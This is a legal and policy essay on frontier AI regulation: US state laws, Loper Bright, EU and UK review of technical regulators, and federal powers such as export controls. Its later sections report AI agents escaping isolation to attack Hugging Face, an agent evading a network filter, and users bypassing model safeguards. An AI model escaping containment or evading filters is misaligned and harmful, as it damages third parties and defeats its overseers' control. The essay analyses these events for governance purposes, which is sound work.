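California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act closely resemble each other. Both put their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan | The developer must publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it | Much the same |
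| Serious incidents | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Oversight | The attorney general enforces the law | The attorney general enforces it, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services monitors developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

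SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Neither law requires a licence or lets an official block a dangerous model. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, so the laws rely more on publicity and companies' concern for their reputations than on the penalty.

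Illinois followed with another frontier safety law, SB 315. According to an explanatory document quoted by Roll Call, the June 2026 draft of a federal AI law would "federalize" all three states' laws and create national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection.

### *Loper Bright* or a stalled Congress

Taylor and his co-authors expect the end of Chevron to give states more responsibility. For AI, the main cause seems to be something else, because states were already acting before *Loper Bright* ended Chevron. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law on 17 May 2024, six weeks before the ruling, and California legislators had introduced SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, that February. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the ruling had little or no bearing on SB 1047, since Chevron concerned federal agencies and federal statutes.

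Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who has proposed his own safety bill, told a panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A politician's explanation is not proof, but this one fits the record. No agency has finished a federal rule on frontier models, so courts have had none to strike down.

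Comparing fields could provide better evidence. If *Loper Bright* were driving the change, states should have become more active in fields where agencies had relied heavily on *Chevron*, such as pollution control, and AI should not stand out. If Congress's inaction were the cause, states should legislate on AI whether or not a federal rule has failed in court, and slow down once Congress passes a law. The analyses that legislative staff write for each bill would also show whether sponsors were reacting to a lost federal rule or to the absence of one. Nobody seems to have done this work. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those totals don't show why states are acting.

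*Loper Bright* probably matters more after state laws pass, when a federal agency that wants to displace them can no longer count on deference.

### What state courts owe state agencies

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not govern how state courts read state law. Hawaii's Supreme Court rejected its reasoning outright in September 2024, writing that judges "should recognize the limits of their expertise". But the ruling can still affect state regulators. Craig found that state courts follow it when a case depends on a federal statute. In one California case, the judges interpreted the federal Clean Water Act for themselves and then found the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance persuasive.

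Ballotpedia (2026) counted at least eight states that had also restricted deference in their own courts since *Loper Bright*. Kentucky, Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana, Missouri, Kansas and Alabama did so by statute in 2025 and 2026. The movement began before the ruling. In 2024, Indiana's legislature told courts to stop deferring on questions of law, and Arizona has a similar statute for certain proceedings (Holland & Knight (2026)).

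Counts of the states whose courts defer to agencies differ because the categories are loose. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 22 states that give agencies "more deference", 7 where courts may defer, and 6 where courts may give an agency's view some weight. The other 15 give no deference. The *State Deference Map* from Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against deference, lists 16 states that have limited it by statute and 9 where courts have done so.

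The three states with frontier laws have kept some respect for their agencies:

- California's courts decide legal questions independently but give an agency's reading weight according to the circumstances, under a 1998 decision called *Yamaha*. Craig quotes a court that says this approach "draws heavily" on *Skidmore*.
- New York's courts generally accept a rational reading that depends on an agency's specialised knowledge. They decide for themselves when the question is simply what the legislature meant.
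- Illinois courts review legal questions afresh, but they give substantial weight to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers.

These differences will matter most in New York. California's SB 53 leaves agencies little to interpret, since a state department may only recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model" to the legislature, but New York's new office can write rules. If the office decided that a model's brief escape from a test environment was a reportable "safety incident", a developer would argue that this was a plain question of legislative intent, and the office would reply that it required technical knowledge. The office would have a better chance with that argument than a federal agency would have in federal court.

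### Federal attempts to displace state law

A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, and told the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models (Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

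An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A state that lost broadband money could argue that the 2021 statute that created the programme does not allow the condition, and a court would interpret that statute without deferring to the administration.

The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commission took more than twice that long, voting 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory is that a company deceives its users if it secretly steers a model's answers towards an aim other than the one they expect, including an ideological one (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*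 (2026)).

The statement has a weak legal basis. As Lawfare points out, it acknowledges that the FTC Act has no express preemption clause. IAPP's *A View from DC* explains that Congress designed the Act to leave room for state consumer protection laws, although a formal FTC trade rule can displace state law. A policy statement is not such a rule. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the commission that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law. This argument is strong when the law is public and the company can disclose how it complies.

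*Loper Bright* helps the states here, because a court would give this new reading of a 1938 phrase only as much weight as its reasoning justified. The statement would barely affect the frontier laws in any case, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident does not make a model's answers less truthful.

Federal pressure may lead states to change their laws even where federal authority is doubtful. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

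Congress could still preempt state laws by statute. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. Trahan's rewrite would preempt only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does, according to an outline she published on 19 November 2026. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

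Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law protects the public better. Suppose federal law required an audit every year, while a state required one every two years but made the auditor examine models that a company uses only internally. Neither law would be plainly stricter. Unless Congress gave that decision to the Commerce Department, courts would make it, and they might disagree with each other.

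Industry wants one national set of AI rules. The trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, and frontier laws can account for little of it because California's and New York's have similar requirements and place their main duties on a handful of rich companies.

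### States and catastrophic risk

Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later, after a group of experts he had appointed published a report on frontier models. Congress has passed no comparable law. More state laws are likely after the 2026 elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

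Different state laws can also serve as experiments. If New York's 72-hour deadline produces early and accurate reports while California's 15 days produce late ones, Congress will know which deadline to copy. This works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because catastrophes are so rare that neither state may ever learn whether its law prevented one. States can learn more from near misses if companies report them and officials in different states compare them.

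State laws can affect people outside the state. Several leading developers are based in California, and a safety plan they follow there also protects people elsewhere. Companies may object that a state is regulating the national economy, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law that in practice changed how farmers in other states kept pigs. Still, California cannot control chip exports or negotiate with China, and it would struggle to enforce its law against a foreign developer that posted a model's weights online.

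States' limited expertise is a weaker objection to state authority than it first appears, because federal agencies are short of expertise too and a state can hire engineers if it is willing to pay them. California sends incident reports to an office that mainly deals with fires and earthquakes, and New York relies on a financial regulator. But at the December panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, questioned whether federal agencies know enough to oversee AI.

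A state can hire technical experts more easily than it can get classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which details are secret and dangerous, and federal law tightly restricts who may know them. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on such tests since 2024. Some state officials hold security clearances, but a clearance does not entitle them to weapons data, and no state has its own nuclear laboratory. The federal government also receives intelligence about foreign groups that try to steal or misuse models before the states do.

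Fiefia accepts much of this. He opposes broad preemption and says of a three-year ban on state rules that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His own bill would still require safety plans and incident reports in Utah. Those are sensible duties for a state to impose while Congress delays, because officials can check without access to secrets whether a company has published a plan or filed a report. A federal agency should decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and no state has yet tried to replace one by law.

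## How EU and UK courts review technical regulators

The European Commission can order a frontier model off the market, a power no American agency clearly has. Neither EU nor British courts have an equivalent of *Chevron*. The EU and the UK have both regulated medicines, chemicals and pollution for decades, so they offer a rough test of whether technical regulation needs judges to defer to agencies on what a statute means.

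### Law and science in the EU courts

A company that objects to a Commission decision can sue in the General Court, and the loser can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Both courts decide for themselves what EU legislation means, but they overturn complex technical or economic assessments only for a "manifest error", a misuse of power or a clear breach of the limits of the regulator's discretion.

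One dispute over appetite suppressants involved both kinds of review. The Commission ordered the drugs' withdrawal in 2000 on medical grounds. In *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), a preliminary order, the Court of Justice warned that judges "may not substitute" their own assessment of the facts for the regulator's on such questions. The Commission still lost, because the courts held in 2002 and 2003 that the relevant directive gave it no power over the drugs' licences, which national authorities had granted.

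*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on scientific uncertainty. In 1998 EU governments, acting through the Council, banned several antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because they feared that bacteria would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, according to *Precautionary Principle*, an analysis in the German Law Journal. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate danger, and it did the same in a companion case that day (court press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). It held that the authorities could act before anyone had proved harm, though not on a purely hypothetical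 risk. They could also reject their scientists' advice if they gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

The Commission did worse in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). It had blocked Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, from buying Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling machines. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had some discretion over economic questions. But in a passage reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, it told judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the Commission's conclusions. The Commission's evidence failed this test, and Agence Europe quotes the Court's description of it as "insufficient,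 incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent".

Manifest-error review can therefore be quite demanding. In 2002 the Court of First Instance overturned three merger prohibitions, including the one against Tetra Laval, and according to Carlin (2006) these defeats pushed the Commission to propose reforms. The Court of Justice (2007) also annulled a Commission decision against the fungicide metalaxyl, because the Commission had wrongly refused to give a manufacturer more time to complete its data. Kalintiri, in *What's in a Name?*, reports a common feeling among competition lawyers that the standard is less deferential than it sounds, but finds it unclear how the standard operates. Nobody has clearly defined which assessments are "complex" enough to qualify for lenient review.

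Strict review may also have made the Commission more cautious. The Commission blocked five mergers in 2001 and only two in the next six years. Companies proposed fewer mergers for part of that period, but the number had recovered by 2007. The drop in blocked mergers resembles the chilling effect that Bullock predicted for American agencies, except that it followed court defeats over evidence rather than over the meaning of a law.

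### What the AI Act leaves to the Commission

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

The Act expressly gives the Commission two ways to adapt this category. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. Unlike the American official under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can either raise or lower its threshold.

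EU legislators also addressed some of the counting problems that a threshold alone creates. According to an explanatory recital in the Act, training includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic text. Counted this way, the small "student" model that learned from a large teacher's output took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is about twice the EU threshold, so the student would probably fall within the Act even without counting the teacher's own training.

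The Commission has filled other gaps with guidelines. Under those issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The university that adapted an open model for medical research used less than 0.01%, so it would not count as the provider of a new model. An American court might give such a guideline some weight under *Skidmore*. The Court of Justice is equally free to reject it, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. But guidelines can restrict the Commission itself. In *Law, Policy, Expertise*, Ibáñez Colomo includes judges' scrutiny of such policy statements among the techniques that keep review effective in competition law.

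If a developer challenged a designation, the court would decide for itself what the Act means by "high-impact capabilities", then review the Commission's test results for manifest error. It would have more freedom over a fine, because the Act gives it full jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase the amount without first finding an error in the calculation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

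### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

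After several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their limits, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself (etailment 2026, *EU-Kommission*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers yet, so the courts have probably had no decision on a frontier model to review.

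### British courts and imprecise words

British judges have insisted on deciding questions of law since *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969). Anisminic, a mining company, lost property in Egypt after the Suez crisis and applied for compensation, but the commission rejected its claim because it misread the rules on who qualified. Parliament had barred courts from questioning the commission's decisions, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a decision based on such a mistake was not a valid decision. Later judges took the case to mean that they could correct almost any legal error by a public body.

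UK courts give regulators more latitude when a statutory term is imprecise. In *South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), the competition authority could investigate a merger of bus companies only if it affected "a substantial part of the United Kingdom". The area in question had about 3% of the country's population. The House of Lords first interpreted "substantial" to mean large or important enough to be worth considering for the purposes of the Act. It then accepted that rational people could disagree about whether South Yorkshire qualified, and said that judges should overturn the authority's answer only if it was irrational.

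Justice Barrett suggested much the same division for American courts, but the US Supreme Court has not said whether judges may use it. For the model that bypassed a restriction for ten minutes, a British court might decide that "loss of control" requires that people were unable to direct the system for a significant time. It could then leave the regulator to decide whether ten minutes was significant.

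British courts also defer on scientific judgement. In *Mott v Environment Agency* (2016), the agency had cut a fisherman's permitted catch from an average of about 600 salmon a year to 30 or fewer, to protect stocks in the River Wye. A judge found flaws in the agency's modelling and called the limits irrational. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that an expert regulator deserves particular latitude when it makes scientific predictions. The fisherman still won compensation on human rights grounds, because the limits had made his fishing right almost worthless.

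### Britain's missing frontier law

The UK has no frontier AI statute for its courts to interpret. In July 2024 the government promised "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill had appeared some 20 months later (Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech*), and its May 2026 programme did not include one (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to agree these principles with other G20 countries in November 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports no timetable for an AI bill. A backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI lacks government support and is unlikely to pass, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers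 Play Catch Up*.

Lack of legal power is a bigger obstacle than lack of expertise. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the UK government's AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts. But the institute relies on developers' cooperation because no statute lets it order a test, and courts cannot give it that power by deferring to it.

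The government is instead adding AI to a cybersecurity bill through an amendment it put forward on 19 October (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He adds that when an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, fears that officials could inspect foreign developers, make them test their models and punish those that refused. She argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier just because an energy company uses its model. Unless ministers clarify the clause, British judges will have to decide what it covers, much as American judges would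 have to interpret "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act.

Much of the detail will come later in regulations, which ministers write and Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Some statutes also let ministers rewrite an Act. In March 2026 the House of Lords backed such a power for the Online Safety Act, so that a minister could respond to illegal AI-generated content. De Wolfe, in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*, quotes a minister who said that "flexibility is essential" because AI changes so fast. Baroness Kidron, an online safety campaigner, objected to giving "one person in one department" the power to undo years of parliamentary work. They disagreed about how much Parliament should delegate, not about judicial deference.

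### Comparing the three systems

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides legal meaning | Courts, which may find the agency's view persuasive | Courts | Courts, but regulators may apply an imprecise term in any rational way |
| How courts review technical judgement | Usually leniently, if the agency explained itself | For manifest error, with a check on the evidence | For irrationality, with extra latitude on scientific predictions |
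| How legislators confer discretion | Express words in a statute, though most AI powers rest on old, general ones | Delegated acts that Parliament or Council can block, and powers to designate models | Regulations by ministers, sometimes including power to amend an Act |
| How readily the legislature amends | Slowly, usually with 60 senators and the President's agreement | More than three years for the AI Act, about eight months for its 2026 amendments | In days if the government insists, but still no frontier AI law |

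The European Commission supervises frontier models even though courts do not defer to its readings of the law. This refutes the strongest version of the argument for *Chevron*, that agencies cannot regulate a fast-moving technology without such deference. But the Commission acts under a recent statute that was written with such models in mind and expressly lets it adapt the rules. An American agency applying a statutory phrase from 1938 to a language model has no comparable advantage. The comparison therefore supports writing new statutes with express delegations, as Bullock proposes, but gives little reason to think that American agencies can manage with their old ones.

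The EU's speed is less impressive than the eight months in the table suggests, because the 2026 amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and a delay is usually easier to agree on than a new duty. The European approach may also discourage developers from releasing models there. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. The UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the British figure, and neither figure measures how much safer the public became.

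Differences in how easily governments can change statutes also limit the comparison. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so it can usually get a statute amended if it thinks a court has read it too narrowly. Parliament can also act quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act and can propose amendments to it. An American agency that loses in court has to persuade Congress to amend the statute, and the other party may control Congress, so a wrong or outdated judicial reading can last much longer.

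European regulators also face fewer lawsuits against their general rules than American ones do. Companies can readily challenge EU decisions addressed to them, but to challenge a general measure in the EU courts they often have to show that it affects them differently from others. Pfizer had to show this before the judges would consider its challenge to the antibiotic ban, although the test has been looser since 2009. In Britain, the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative claims, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament. In the United States, trade groups routinely sue over major rules as soon as an agency issues them. The standard of review could therefore determine whether many more rules survive there than in Britain or the EU.

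## What the change means for frontier and catastrophic AI risk

Most of the powers that the federal government could use on frontier models never depended much on *Chevron*. In the month after *Loper Bright*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* whether existing statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing such models. Their short answer was "no", because a licensing programme for a transformative technology normally needs new legislation. The same would have been true a year earlier, when *Chevron* still applied. Existing statutes do allow smaller steps.

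| Power | What it allows | Would Chevron have helped? | Would the major questions doctrine block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | Commerce collects reports from companies | Little, since the Act grants wide discretion | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act: contracts and supplies | The President puts government orders first or allocates scarce goods | Perhaps slightly | Probably, if he used it to license models |
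| Export controls | Commerce requires a licence to send technology abroad or release it to foreigners | Hardly, since the statute restricts court review | Uncertain |
| Emergency economic powers | The President restricts dealings that involve foreign interests | Little | Probably, if he used them to control American developers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The commission investigates and sues over unfair or deceptive practices | Somewhat, for a general rule | Yes for licensing, no for an ordinary case |
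| Voluntary testing | Developers share models with the government before release | No | No |

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to collect reports on how developers trained their largest models, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Bullock and his co-authors trace this duty to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted that words like "appropriate" give an agency discretion, so the department had little need for *Chevron* deference.

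Critics said the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues answer that safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. They were more troubled that the reporting duty had no end date, because earlier surveys under section 705 had recorded an industry's condition at one moment. Commerce had last surveyed AI in 1994. A developer could have challenged the missing end date in court, but the major questions doctrine would probably not have defeated the duty, because reporting is a much smaller requirement than licensing.

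No court had to decide the question. The department began requiring reports by January 2024. That September, it proposed a formal rule that would have required developers to report every quarter. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

The Act's stronger powers would be harder to defend in court. Title I lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, so in theory he could reserve scarce chips for developers that met safety conditions. No President has used the allocation power since the Cold War. LawAI notes that the Supreme Court recently relied on the major questions doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, and expects courts to be similarly sceptical of broad claims under this Act.

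Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, also doubt that the Act lets the government make developers submit models for vetting. Ball wrote in 2024 that the Act plainly allowed the reporting duty. The two views are compatible because reporting test results requires a company to give up much less than handing over the model does.

### The export order of June 2026

The government's most forceful action so far came under export-control law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use, and officials had heard that users could get around those safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both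 models from everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without notice and comment. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

It is doubtful that using a model amounts to exporting it, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release of that technology. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but under its own rules, giving compiled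 software to a foreigner in America is not an export, even though an expert might reconstruct the source code from it.

*Chevron* would have been little help to the department with this argument. Courts mostly reserved *Chevron* deference for readings adopted through a formal procedure, and the department gave this one in a confidential letter. The disputed word, "release", also comes from the department's own regulations. Courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own rules under a separate doctrine, which *Loper Bright* did not change, but only if the reading reflects considered judgement and does not surprise people.

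The statute matters more than either doctrine. Govinfo's *Title 50* shows that Congress exempted export-control functions from the APA's rules on notice and comment and on judicial review. The judicial-review exemption covers section 706, on which *Loper Bright* rests. A company can still argue that the department acted unconstitutionally or plainly beyond its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. A software firm, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The department ended the order a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

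Export controls also leave a large gap because they generally do not cover software that anyone may download. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous model's weights without needing a licence.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorizes most American sanctions, would have been a weaker basis for the order. The Act deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, and an amendment protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject an attempt to use it to vet American models.

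### Consumer protection and voluntary tests

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a developer and sue it over unfair or deceptive practices. Since 1994 its statute has defined an unfair practice as one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A deception claim can be simpler, since the commission would not need a new reading of the law to sue a company that advertised safeguards it did not have.

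Chevron might have helped the commission defend a general rule, such as one calling it unfair to release a frontier model without outside tests. But courts had often declined to apply Chevron to the commission, and a licensing system built on a phrase from 1938 would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Bullock and his co-authors thought the commission might use its powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them for licensing.

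The government doesn't need the power to compel developers if testing is voluntary. Leading developers already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. Ball and Frazier propose giving it two or three weeks to test a model before release. If it found that a model could break into important computer systems, the government's cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, towns and companies prepare.

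Competitors that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust suit, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Bullock and his co-authors suggest that AI developers could use section 708 to agree on common safety standards or a joint pause.

### Whether anyone could have stopped OpenAI

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had taken part in a test of hacking skills that was supposed to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

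No agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop training before 20 July, because nobody in government would have known whom to order. Even after that date, no federal statute clearly allowed it:

- Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department could have demanded an account of the attack. The President might have claimed power under Title I to make OpenAI do other work first, but he would have risked losing in court.
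- An export letter could have kept foreign nationals, including OpenAI's own employees, away from the models. That might have slowed the training, but American staff could lawfully have continued it.
- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Bullock and his co-authors thought he was unlikely to use it against AI, and Ball and Frazier think it would require a stretched reading.
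- The Federal Trade Commission could have asked a federal court for an injunction. It would have had to connect the training to a likely violation of consumer law, although the immediate victim was another technology company.

Restoring Chevron would not have removed these obstacles. The FRONTIER Act would have removed some of them by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development. But the attack on Hugging Face apparently killed nobody, so the Secretary could have suspended the training only by finding that something much worse was imminent.

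### Pauses, subpoenas and a moral obligation

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The company also delayed its next release.

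These pauses came sooner than any rule could have, and the September pause went further than any agency clearly had the authority to order. But OpenAI decided what to stop, for how long, and what evidence would justify restarting, and another company in the same position could have chosen not to pause.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in the summer (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*) and confirmed it on 30 September. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following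 safety failures*. The request for marketing material would fit a deception case. Such a case could penalize a developer for false promises about safety, but it would be less of a risk to a developer that had made no promises.

The day before the commission confirmed its investigation, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson calling the commitments "voluntary". President Trump said the agreement was "morally" binding. Nobody can enforce the accord itself, but a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored its promises could face a deception claim.

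### Ball's warning about informal pressure

In 2024, Ball predicted that officials would turn to private requests that no court reviews. The prediction drew on *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case from that summer about officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts. The justices dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injury. Ball thought the dismissal would encourage "governance by email".

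The events of 2026 look much like his prediction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause its release before issuing the export order. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another export order makes such requests hard to refuse. The center opposes the administration on most issues, but the sequence of events supports its argument. By its terms, President Trump's executive order of 2 June created no licensing requirement for new models.

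The pattern is real, but *Loper Bright* probably did little to cause it. Officials were already collecting reports from developers in early 2024, before publishing any rule and while *Chevron* was still in force. The pressure on OpenAI in 2026 worked because the Commerce Department had just used a strong formal power that is largely free from judicial review. *Chevron* would not have given the department a better public procedure for vetting models, since no statute provided one.

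A developer punished for refusing a request can go to court, so Ball's claim that courts cannot review such pressure is only partly right. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which would have cut it off from federal business. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that a court temporarily blocked those sanctions. The Supreme Court also held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing someone else's speech. But when a developer agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, a judge will probably never see it. The public may not see the standards either, because the administration has reportedly kept its August framework for testing frontier models secret.

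### Two kinds of mistake

Governments have often regulated after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for a disaster before regulating could fail with AI, because people might not recover from an accident with a system more capable than they are.

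A mistaken restriction can also do harm, as critics of the June order argued. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", the people who find and fix software weaknesses. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. A ban on all training and testing could have the same effect, because developers need evaluations to learn whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations.

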